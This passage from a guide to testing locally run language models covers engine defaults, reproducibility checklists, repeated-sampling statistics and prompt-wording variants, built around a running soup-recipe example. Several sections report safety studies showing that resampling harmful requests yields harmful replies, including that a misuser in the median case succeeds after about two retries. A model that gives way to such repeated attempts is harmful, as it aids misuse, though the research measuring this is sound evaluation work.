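These results come from Ollama 0.13.5, and later versions may behave differently. The extra token may never reach the soup developer's model, because she lets Ollama apply the template. The penalty could affect her, since she never set one.

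Other defaults can alter the prompt before the model reads it. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment ruined by Ollama's default context length of 4,096 tokens, which limits the prompt and reply combined. With space reserved for the reply, about 2,050 tokens remained for prompts that typically had 5,500. The server cut off the rest and recorded only a warning in its log. All three models solved almost none of the tasks. One produced malformed output 79% of the time, a problem that disappeared once the researchers raised the limit.

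The soup recipe is short enough to fit, but the engine might cut off part of a forty-page contract. If the missing part contains the answer, the model can reasonably reply that the document gives no answer, and the developer would wrongly blame the model. If the full contract really has no answer, the same reply passes even though the model received only part of the text, just as it could pass when a bug removed the recipe.

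A request can also change from one day to the next if the model's chat template includes the date. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) used a Llama 3.1 model with such a template and fixed the date so that the same question produced the same request text every day. The researchers also found that their downloaded copy of the model had the wrong template, which was much shorter, although its weights were identical to the original's.

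Sometimes the model never runs. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) asked small models to call a tool and included a list of available tools in the request. Ollama rejected this request for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before it reached the model. The test program then saved a general error message as if the model had written it, so a simple analysis would have scored both models at 0%. When llama.cpp ran the same model files, it accepted the request and both models replied. Better logging would prevent the false score, but the two engines would still handle the request differently.

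### What exact repetition requires

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, asked which conditions someone has to know to reproduce a model's calculations exactly, so that an inspector could check what an AI company claims to have run on its computers. The study used two common engines on NVIDIA GPUs and compared the models' calculated probabilities, which is stricter than comparing the text.

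Repeated runs gave identical results when these conditions stayed fixed:

- the model of GPU, although two separate cards of the same model agreed
- the exact weights, in the number format actually used
- the way the work was divided between several GPUs
- the versions of the engine and the mathematical libraries beneath it, and any custom code
- the batch size at every step

Updating NVIDIA's software from version 12.8 to 12.9 did not change the results. The model's internal values differed by 1 to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1. The number of other requests in a batch affected the results, but their content did not.

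The one exception was some code for models with compressed weights. It used atomic additions, in which parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so the popular explanation that Thinking Machines disputes was correct here. On the same GPU, one compressed copy of an 8-billion-weight model gave identical results with one piece of code and varying results with another. Cankaya found such code rare in current engines.

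The list covers only rounding, so a tester has to add the temperature, the seed and the other sampling settings. It comes from vLLM and the transformers library on NVIDIA hardware, while the soup developer runs Ollama on an old laptop. She can use it as a guide to what to record, but she has to test whether her machine gives the same reply each time she runs the same prompt.

### The checklist

Few researchers write all this down. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 machine-learning papers that ran models locally and published no code, and found that only 36% named the engine. The checks below start with the machine and end with a full repeat, so that each can rely on the ones before it.

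1. Record the processor, the graphics card, the amount of memory and the driver version. Look at the engine's log while the model is loaded to see whether it is using the graphics card, because an engine may move some of the work to the main processor when memory runs short.

2. Record the engine's version and turn off automatic updates. Ask the running server for its version, since an old process can keep running after an update.

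3. Save the digest of the model file, a long code calculated from the file's contents. Ollama uses SHA-256 digests as identifiers. A name that ends in "latest" can point to a different file next month, while a digest changes if a single byte does.

4. Save the complete text that the model receives after the engine has applied the chat template. Fix any date in it, count the start tokens, and compare the template with the one that the model's developer published.

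5. Set the context length and the maximum reply length in the request itself. *Declarative Skills* warns that on a Mac, Ollama's desktop app can ignore a context length set outside the request. Compare the token count that the engine returns with the length of the full text, and read the log for warnings. With a long document, also ask about something in its first paragraph and something in its last.

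6. Set the temperature, the top-p threshold, the repetition penalty and the seed explicitly, even where the default is the wanted value. Use the temperature that users will get, and add a run at 0 for tracing faults. To check that the engine reads a setting, give it an extreme value and watch the replies. At temperature 2, different seeds should soon produce different text. Asked to write "soup" thirty times, a model should manage much better with a penalty of 1.0 than with a very high one.

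7. Send one request at a time and save the order. Either turn off prefix caching, reload the model before each call, or record that the cache was active. At temperature 0, send the request once after loading the model, again straight away, and a third time after an unrelated request, and compare the replies character by character. A difference on the second or third call points to the cache.

8. Save each request and reply in full, with the reason for stopping, the token counts and any error code. Keep errors apart from replies, so that a refused request doesn't count as a wrong answer.

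9. Restart the computer, rebuild the setup from the saved settings alone and send the request again at temperature 0. If the reply differs, compare the text that reached the model and the sampling settings before suspecting the arithmetic, because these produced the largest differences that Pape and colleagues could trace.

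## Repeating the same request

Once the soup developer has saved the settings, she can measure how often the model passes by sending the same request repeatedly, under the conditions her users will have, and counting the passes. This is the easiest of the five changes because the recipe, the question and the scoring rule all stay the same.

### Ten new calls

She decides on ten calls and follows this procedure:

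1. Start every call from an empty conversation. If she typed the question again below the first reply, the model would read its own earlier answer and might copy it. Her script should send the same list of messages each time and leave out earlier replies.

2. Give each call a new seed, and write the seeds down first. She picks 43 to 52.

3. Keep the temperature at 0.7, the setting that users will get. Jarmak warns against lowering it just to get steadier results.

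4. Fix the number of calls before sending the first.

5. Keep every reply, including failures and errors.

The original call with seed 42 doesn't count towards the ten. If it had failed, she would probably have edited her instruction instead of starting this test, so it was always going to be a pass. For the same reason, the count goes back to zero if she edits the instruction halfway through.

When a system can change a database or files, those also need to be reset before each run. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on office tasks such as changing a hotel booking, and reset the database before every attempt. Otherwise, the booking might already have been changed when the second attempt began.

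### What a run of passes proves

If the pass rate is p and the calls are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is pⁿ. The exact lower bound is the pass rate at which this chance is 5%, so

p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Calls, all passed | Lower bound on the pass rate | Chance of missing a failure that occurs one time in ten | Time at 40 seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 40 seconds |
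| 3 | 37% | 73% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 55% | 59% | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 74% | 35% | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 86% | 12% | 13 minutes |
| 29 | 90% | 5% | 19 minutes |
| 59 | 95% | 0.2% | 39 minutes |
| 299 | 99% | practically zero | 3.3 hours |

The first few repeats raise the bound the most. Seven minutes of computing raises it from 5% to 74%, while getting from 95% to 99% takes another 240 calls. After n passes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

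The third column answers a question that is useful for planning. If a failure has probability f on each call, n calls reveal it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. To make this at least 95%, the developer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

For a failure that occurs one time in ten, this gives 28.4, so she needs 29 calls. With only ten calls, she would miss such a failure about a third of the time.

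Suppose that nine of her ten replies pass and one offers "three to four days". The exact method from the single-call case gives a lower bound of 61%, down from 74%. If she needs to demonstrate a pass rate of at least 95%, she can plan for 59 calls with no failures or 93 calls with at most one, but she has to choose in advance. If she plans for 59, sees a failure and then carries on to 93, she gives the model a second chance to qualify, and the bound no longer has its stated 95% confidence.

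### Repeats that are only copies

All of this depends on the calls being independent. With greedy decoding on a fixed setup, the repeats may all be copies of one run, but the formula would still give a lower bound of 94% after fifty passes.

In the invented example from the previous section, greedy decoding always starts with "The" and passes, although "Three" is almost as probable. At a temperature of 1, the model starts with "Three" in about 41% of calls. If those replies go on to give a storage time, they fail, and the pass rate is at most about 59%.

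In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for harmful requests. They gave five models 313 such requests without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each request they generated one greedy reply and 10,000 sampled replies at a temperature of 1, and a separate model judged which replies were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
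|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would show at least one "harmful" reply. The comparison also changes the temperature and hugely increases the number of replies at the same time. Even so, the researchers would have learned almost nothing about the sampled replies from fifty more greedy ones.

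Ordinary repetition is too slow for failures this rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 calls, the soup developer would need 29,956 calls, or two weeks on her laptop. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal values to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model q, and correct for the alteration:

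estimated failure rate = (1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x), with the sum running over k sampled replies.

Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is the original model's probability of producing that reply. If a harmful reply has probability 0.0002 in the original model and 0.02 in the altered one, each occurrence in the altered model's output counts as a hundredth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates, but it requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary requests to Ollama don't provide.

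Copies can also appear at a temperature of 0.7. If the developer's script sends seed 42 every time, she may get ten identical replies and mistake them for ten independent passes. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the researchers generated 100 replies for each combination of prompt and temperature, and confirmed that all 100 were different before estimating failure rates. That check is too strict for the soup test, because two independent calls can easily produce the same nine-word sentence. She can instead check that the saved requests contain ten different seeds, having already confirmed during setup that the engine uses them.

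Replies with different text aren't necessarily independent either. Calls can influence each other through the engine's cache, or drift together if something on the machine changes. Zhou and colleagues checked for this in their programming tests and found that, on problems with mixed results, runs with neighbouring numbers agreed no more often than runs further apart. This is reassuring, but the numbers were only labels within one batch job and may not have matched the order in which the replies were generated. Zhou and colleagues recommend recording the time of each request or mixing the order. The developer can do both by sending unrelated requests between her ten calls and saving the times.

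Repeating a request with greedy decoding does not always produce the same reply. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build websites, compares an agent working alone with the same agent helped by a simulated user who speaks up only after a failed first attempt. The temperature was 0 throughout, so the first attempts should have had the same results in both conditions. Yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one and failed in the other, and on one project the first-attempt score fell from 30% to zero. An agent building a website takes many steps, and each small difference changes what it sees next, so a one-sentence reply on an otherwise idle laptop should vary much less. Even if the developer's greedy replies do vary, they don't measure the pass rate at temperature 0.7.

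### Seeds and temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests from two public collections. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, using a different seed each time, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. A request "flips" if a model's five replies to it at one temperature don't all get the same label.

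| Requests that flip at a temperature of | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Most requests got the same label all five times, even at a temperature of 1. The requests whose labels changed were mostly borderline, and labels changed far more often for copyright requests than for the rest. Some changes were small, such as from refusal to partial help. Over all 20 runs of each request, labels changed for 24.9% of requests on average across the four models. This fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as full help.

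Five seeds will miss many unstable requests. If a request gets a different label one time in twenty, five calls reveal this only 23% of the time, so more seeds would have produced higher flip rates.

Larsen also calculated how often a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of the five. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. With all 20 runs pooled across temperatures, one reply matched the majority 92.5% of the time, which a tester could take as support for relying on a single call.

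But these percentages are averages over 876 requests, most of which hardly vary. The soup developer has one request and doesn't know whether it is among the stable ones. The single reply was also one of the five used to determine the majority, which raises the agreement. A majority can also hide what she is looking for, because a model that refuses three times and helps twice counts as refusing.

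Larsen recommends one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This is reasonable for classifying hundreds of requests by their usual label, but three passes on one request only give a lower bound of 37% on its pass rate.

The study is a single-author preprint, and its models are small and no longer new. The replies came from vLLM in batches of 32, so they may have flipped more often at temperature 0 than they would for a tester sending one request at a time.

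### Changes that come from the scorer

Some of Larsen's flips came from the judge, Claude. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text with all five seeds for 643 requests, and Claude gave mixed labels to only one of these. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 154 requests, and Claude gave mixed labels to nine. The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed.

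The measured flip rate also depends on how the replies are judged. A larger Llama model labelled 35,005 of the same replies and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. The most common disagreement involved 1,580 replies that the Llama judge labelled as refusals and Claude labelled as partial help. When Larsen kept only the replies on which the judges agreed, the overall flip rate for the two models involved fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge noise explains only part of that drop, because borderline replies are the hardest to label and also the most likely to reflect a real change in the model.

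*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports more noise in a small check of another judge. The judge scored 82 pairs of an answer and a grading criterion twice, and gave the same verdict both times on 71 of them (86.6%).

If the soup developer uses a second model as her scorer, she can measure this without running the tested model again. She saves the ten replies and has the scorer judge each one again. Any change in a verdict must come from the scorer.

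### Steady averages, changing verdicts

Singh and Vempati (2026) avoided judge noise in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* by scoring with a fixed program. Their test has 28 tasks with particle physics software, such as writing a configuration file or finding the error in a log. For the repeat study, they ran the whole set five times on ten local models, using Ollama on one workstation and leaving the serving settings unchanged.

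Each model's overall results barely changed between runs. The typical standard deviation was 0.013 for the mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.94 for the number of tasks passed. But the verdict changed at least once for 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task.

The two findings are consistent because each model had about five unstable tasks, and when one changed from pass to failure, another often changed the other way. If each of the five were a coin toss, the number of passes would have a standard deviation of √(5 × 0.25), or about 1.1, close to the 0.94 that Singh and Vempati measured. The average is mostly reliable for comparing models, but not for predicting whether a particular task will work. Singh and Vempati also warn against ranking models that are only one or two passes apart.

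The other 231 combinations kept the same verdict in all five runs, but that doesn't make them all reliable. A model that passes a task 90% of the time will still pass it five times in a row 59% of the time. Some combinations also failed every time. Gemma 3 4B passed only four of the 28 tasks on average, with a range of three to five, so most of its steady verdicts were failures. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, separates cases where every run gives the same correct verdict from cases where every run gives the same wrong one.

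In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) found even more instability with coding assistants. Their test has 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, which makes 32 test points. They ran it five times with GLM-5.1 on their own hardware. The overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But in the formal checks, such as whether the finished code passes its tests, 15 points passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 had mixed results. These tasks take many steps, so they can go wrong in many more places than the soup example.

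### At least one pass, or all of them

The same five runs can support two very different claims. For a model with a pass rate of 0.7,

- the chance of at least one pass in five calls is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%
- the chance that all five calls pass is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

Researchers write the first as pass@k and the second as pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Averaged over many tasks, they are the "ceiling" and "floor" from the earlier ten-task example. The notation is easy to misread, and a score reported as "99.8% with five attempts" may come from a model that fails three attempts in ten.

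To estimate these figures from n recorded runs with c passes, researchers count groups of k runs, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k).

The developer has nine passes in ten calls. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten calls, and 126 of them leave out the failed one, so she estimates a 50% chance of five passes in a row. Raising the observed pass rate of 0.9 to the fifth power would give 59%, but that method overestimates the chance on average. *Bank-World* (2026) adds that the estimate applies to future calls only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays fixed.

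| Model and test | Attempts per task | Passed at least once | Average pass rate | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One invented task with a pass rate of 0.7 | 5 | 99.8% | 70% | 17% |
| GLM-5.1, Podivilov and colleagues | 5 | 97% | 72.5% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues | 20 | 89.35% | 51.70% | 10.93% |

The first two rows have similar average pass rates but very different results in the last column. If each of the 32 GLM-5.1 points had a pass rate of 72.5%, only about 20% would pass five times in a row. The true figure is 47% because many points always pass and a few rarely do. An average pass rate can't show how consistent a model is, so a tester has to keep each task's results separately.

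The last row comes from the office tasks that Li and colleagues gave to 18 recent models, so the problem also affects newer models than the ones Larsen tested. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average pass rate, 66.50%, but passed only 47.53% of the tasks in all 20 attempts.

The figure that matters depends on what happens after a failure. A programmer whose tests catch a bad solution can ask for another, so one good attempt in five may be enough. The soup developer's users ask once and can't tell that "three to four days" isn't in the recipe, so for them the pass rate of a single call matters. If ten of them ask a model with a pass rate of 0.7, the chance that all ten get a right answer is about 3%.

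Repeating a harmful request helps people who want to misuse the model. Larsen examined the 454 combinations of model and request in which the model had fully helped at least once in 20 runs. In the median combination, someone who kept asking could expect to succeed after two attempts.

### Retrying until it passes

Testers are often tempted to resend a request after a failure. If a tester resends it until the model passes and records only that last call, she will record a pass for any model that can pass at all. A model with a 20% pass rate needs five attempts on average and one with a 99% pass rate usually needs one, but both get the same entry, so the entry doesn't show how often the model passes.

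Recording the failed calls fixes most of the problem. If the fourth call is the first to pass, the accurate record is one pass in four, which gives a lower bound of 1.3% on the pass rate. Recording only the passing call would raise that bound to 5% and hide the three failures.

Repeating whole batches has the same effect, though it looks more respectable. Suppose a tester wants to report five passes out of five, which gives a lower bound of 55% on the pass rate. A model with a true pass rate of 50% passes all five in about 3% of batches. If the tester runs up to ten batches and reports the first perfect one, the chance of getting one rises to 27%, although the bound is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. Jarmak makes the same objection to reporting only the best of several runs, which "identifies the luckiest draw".

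The code may also retry requests automatically. Many programs resend a request when the reply has the wrong format, and a test run through such a program counts the final reply as a first attempt. If the finished assistant will retry in the same way, the developer can treat the whole loop as one call, as long as she notes this in the record. She should still save the rejected replies, because they show how often the model got the format wrong.

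Some calls should be retried. Singh and Vempati repeat a call if the infrastructure failed, for example because of a server error or a missing response, but never because of the reply's content or score. Four calls to one online model returned an error and no text, so the researchers sent those calls again with the same settings. In the repeat study, 20 of the 140 replies from Gemma 4 26B reached the length limit, and the researchers scored those as they were instead of retrying the calls.

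They also count timeouts as infrastructure failures, which is harder to justify on a slow laptop. A call may time out because the computer was busy, but also because the model was repeating itself endlessly, a failure users would notice. The developer can avoid most of the ambiguity by setting a maximum reply length that her laptop can reach well before the timeout. An endless reply then stops at the limit and gets a score like any other.

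## Changing the wording

The soup developer's ten repeats measure how the model answers one exact request, but her users will ask in their own words. A model that reliably shows the behaviour should still pass when she rewords the request.

### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Variant of the soup request |
|---|---|
| Layout and punctuation | The same words, with quotation marks around the recipe and two blank lines before the question |
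| Paraphrase | "What is the fridge life of this soup?" |
| Order of the parts | The question above the recipe instead of below it |
| Required output format | The original question, followed by "Reply in JSON with the fields in_document (true or false) and days (a number or null)" |

JSON is a text format made of named fields, which other programs can read easily.

These changes can affect the same model very differently. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and measured how much accuracy eight models lost. The table shows how many percentage points four of the models lost under the worst change of each kind.

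| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to single words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the question lowered the score of every model except GPT-5 by about a point or less, while a few characters around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 21 points. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language, so a hurried user's rewording could lower scores more.

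### Checking that a variant asks the same thing

It is easy to write a variant that changes the question by accident:

| Faulty variant | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Roughly how many days would a soup like this keep?" | It asks for an estimate, so "three to four days" is a fair reply |
| "Does the recipe say how long the soup keeps?" | It asks about the recipe instead of the soup and hints at the right answer |
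| "How long does the soup keep in the freezer?" | It is a different question, and so a new case |
| "Is it wrong to keep this soup for more than two days?" | It is a yes-or-no question, so the scoring rule no longer fits |

Published tests contain similar faults. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had a model rewrite 12,000 instructions in five ways that they call semantically equivalent. One way adds hedges such as "roughly", and another adds unrelated background such as historical trivia. Some of the change in the replies may therefore be a sensible response to a different request. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used software to find medical synonyms, and one of the example replacements turns "auscultation" (listening to the body) into "stethoscope".

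According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), variants measure the same thing only if they keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The JSON request changes the answer format, so by this standard it is not a wording variant. It is still worth testing in its own comparison, but its results do not belong in an average with the others.

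Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, check their variants with a program. Both versions must allow the same set of answers and use the vocabulary of the task, neither may reverse the question, and they must not be near-copies of each other. The check for reversed questions addresses a flaw in an earlier version of the test, which included an instruction that swapped the meanings of the answers. This made every model look less consistent than it was, and they withdrew that version after review. The program can't determine whether two instructions require the same judgement, and nobody independent has checked the forty pairs.

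The soup developer has only a few variants, so she can check them by hand before running them. She gives each one to a colleague with the recipe and asks what a correct reply would be. If the colleague answers "about three days", the developer rewrites that variant. She also sends each variant to the model with the control recipe, which contains the sentence about two days in the refrigerator. If the reply isn't "Two days", the variant may be unclear, or the model may not be using the recipe.

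### Wording or chance

If the model passes once on the original question and fails once on a paraphrase, the change in wording may not have caused the failure. The model might also have failed on a second call with the original question.

Bellibatlu and colleagues separate the two by sending every item with one wording, again with the same wording, and then with a different one. They tested 25 models as judges, meaning that the models assessed texts instead of writing them. The effect of the wording is

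Δ = (agreement between two wordings) − (agreement between two identical requests).

Two judges who rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 show why the second term is necessary.

| Judge | Agreement between two wordings | Agreement between identical requests | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.8% | 100% | −33.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, in one of two setups | 62.8% | 63.0% | −0.2 points |

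Llama gave the same rating every time until the wording changed, while DeepSeek changed its rating just as often when the wording stayed the same. Without the repeated runs, both judges would look about equally sensitive to wording.

Wording may still affect DeepSeek despite this result. If a judge often answers identical requests differently, changing the wording can't lower its agreement much further, so Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion when agreement between identical requests is below 90%. In an early trial, a wrong decoding setting lowered this agreement to 86.4% and hid the entire wording effect.

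How much of the variation comes from wording depends on what the test measures. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models that accept images rated a robot's progress. The standard deviation of their ratings was 0.09 across ten identical requests and 0.52 across paraphrases. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variation in originality and repeated sampling explained 11%, but for fluency, prompts explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%.

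Greedy decoding doesn't solve the problem. Repeats at temperature 0 are usually identical, so every change of verdict looks like an effect of the wording. But if "The" and "Three" are almost equally probable as the first token, one extra blank line may be enough to reverse their ranking. At a temperature of 0.7, the same shift in probability would hardly change the pass rate. The developer therefore repeats each variant at the temperature her users will get, and shuffles the calls so that a change on the laptop doesn't affect only one variant.

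### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Researchers disagree about how much of this sensitivity is real. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam (Sadrieh, 2026), describes the studies that made it a concern. Sclar and colleagues compared formats that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrases with 20 models and 39 tasks, on more than 6.5 million instances. They found that the wording changed both the models' scores and their ranking, and argued for testing with many prompts by default.

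In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) reply that much of the sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six tests, using 12 prompt templates per test and greedy decoding, and scored the results in two ways.

The older method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, without using a written reply. One of the templates asks for the answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a reply would be unlikely to begin with a bare "B", and the probability of "B" may be a poor guide to which option the model would choose. In the newer method, a second model reads the full reply and compares it with the correct answer.

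On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the older scoring method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the order never changes.

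A simple program can score answers instead of a language model. On maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings almost as stable as the second model's (0.959 against 0.965). But on questions about stories, a program that counted matching words gave "Fifty years" only half marks when the expected answer was "50 years".

The soup developer could create the same problem with a program that searches replies for "does not say". If she asks "What fridge life does the recipe state?", the model may well reply "The recipe does not state one". The program would then count five correct replies as failures. She should read every failure before blaming the wording.

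Hua and colleagues also had people judge the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same for every template on 73% of the questions overall, and on 52% of the graduate-level science questions. Overall, the other 27% got a right answer with some templates and a wrong one with others, even when people did the scoring. The researchers present the result as evidence of stability, and it does support their claim about average scores, but the variation matters more to someone who needs a right answer to a particular question.

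### Facts, opinions and medical questions

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares questions that have a correct answer with questions about opinions and values. It uses three datasets of each type and four model families at temperature 0. Its consistency score is the share of a question's variants that get the most common answer, so a question with the same answer on nine of ten variants scores 0.9.

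| Change | Questions with a correct answer | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different labels for the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| All changes | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The results partly support Hua and colleagues, because paraphrases rarely changed a factual answer. But some sensitivity remained even though the scoring treated "1" and "A" as the same answer when they stood for the same option. Answers to opinion questions were less stable overall, perhaps because these questions have no correct answer and the model's response depends more on how they are presented.

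Part of the option-order effect, the largest in the table, may come from the scorer. Kamal and colleagues describe converting replacement labels back to the original letters, but they don't describe matching shuffled options by their content. If a model chose "Paris" every time and Paris moved from A to C, a scorer that compared only letters would count a change of answer.

The soup question has a correct answer, so the left-hand column is the better guide. But the model may still treat "fridge life" as a request for kitchen advice, much as it may treat the wording of an opinion question as a cue.

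The evidence from healthcare is weaker. Alkaeed tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and three specialised medical models, on 100 questions from a medical exam collection. The rate of valid responses was 98 to 99% with the original wording, about 96% after word substitutions, and 93 to 95% after changes to the sentence structure. But the paper sometimes describes this rate as the share of valid replies and sometimes as the share of correct answers, and figures such as 99.23% can't be a share of 100 single replies. The paper also doesn't compare these results with repeats of identical requests, so chance could explain part of the decline.

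One of Alkaeed's examples shows both sides of the dispute. A model gave a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a JSON field called "answer", as requested. After a word substitution, it gave the same diagnosis but called the field "My answer is", so a program looking for "answer" would have found nothing. After a change in sentence structure, it diagnosed pulmonary oedema, which was wrong however it was scored.

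Using a second model to judge the answers can also make the results depend on wording, because the judge has its own prompt. In the tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, rewording the judge's instruction lowered agreement by 18.1 points for coherence ratings and 5.7 points for yes-or-no verdicts on facts, after subtracting ordinary variation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that paraphrasing a judge's prompt could reverse the ranking of the models being judged, and that combining several prompts made the verdicts more robust.

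Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it could compare each reply with the correct answer, so these findings don't contradict theirs. If the soup developer uses a model as her scorer, she should give it the recipe and her rule and ask for a pass or fail instead of a rating.

The studies suggest that poor scoring caused many of the largest gaps, but smaller real effects remain and vary by model and question. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variation in some models' results to changes in the prompt. Because they ran each condition only once, this share includes ordinary variation between runs, and they call it an upper bound.

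### Changing the output format

The particle physics test by Singh and Vempati includes the same five requests in two forms. The model either writes commands in the physics software's own syntax or fills in named JSON fields, which an ordinary program turns into commands. They tested 42 deployments, each a model on a particular service, which gives 210 replies in each form.

With the native syntax, 21 of the 210 replies passed, compared with 159 with the structured form. The structured form also improved the mean score for 41 of the 42 deployments. Many native-syntax replies failed on details, such as writing "tbar" for the antitop quark where the software requires "t~".

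The two forms did not have equal scoring rules, however. Chat models often put markers called code fences around commands or JSON. The scorers for native syntax rejected any reply with these markers, while the scorers for the structured form removed them first. To measure the effect, Singh and Vempati rescored the replies of 17 local deployments, 85 in each form, under the same rule for both:

| Scoring rule | Native syntax | Structured form |
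|---|---|---|
| Strict for native, tolerant for structured | 2 passes | 72 passes |
| Strict for both | 2 passes | 20 passes |
| Tolerant for both | 11 passes | 72 passes |

In this subset, the structured form passed 36 times as often under unequal rules. When the rules were equal, it passed 10 times as often under the strict rule and between 6 and 7 times as often under the tolerant one. The advantage is real, but its size depends heavily on the scorer. Singh and Vempati haven't rescored all 42 deployments under equal rules, and they treat the 21 native passes as a lower bound.

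The format may not account for all of the improvement either. The structured prompts also list the information the model has to supply, which the native prompts don't do in the same way. In a related system with four local models, switching to a structured form raised the number of passes only from 2 to 8 out of 61. Adding code that checked the output and carried over the values in the user's request raised it to 52.

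The soup developer's JSON request has the same weakness. The field "in_document" hints that the answer may be missing, so a higher pass rate wouldn't prove that JSON itself helps. She can test this with a third request that includes the same hint but asks for an ordinary sentence. She also needs to grade all three forms by the same rule. A reply fails if it states that the answer is missing but gives one anyway, whether in a sentence or in JSON with "in_document" set to false and "days" set to 4. If the JSON is unreadable, she records a format failure and judges the content separately.

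### Six variants, five repeats

The developer now tests six variants, all with ordinary sentences as replies. She sends each one five times at a temperature of 0.7, in mixed order and with different seeds. The 30 calls take 20 minutes. The results are invented:

| Variant | Passes out of 5 |
|---|---|
| "How many days does the soup keep in the refrigerator?" (original) | 5 |
| Original with quotation marks around the recipe | 5 |
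| Original with the question above the recipe | 4 |
| "How long can I keep this soup in the fridge?" | 5 |
| "What is the fridge life of this soup?" | 1 |
| "For how many days after cooking can I eat this soup if I refrigerate it?" | 4 |

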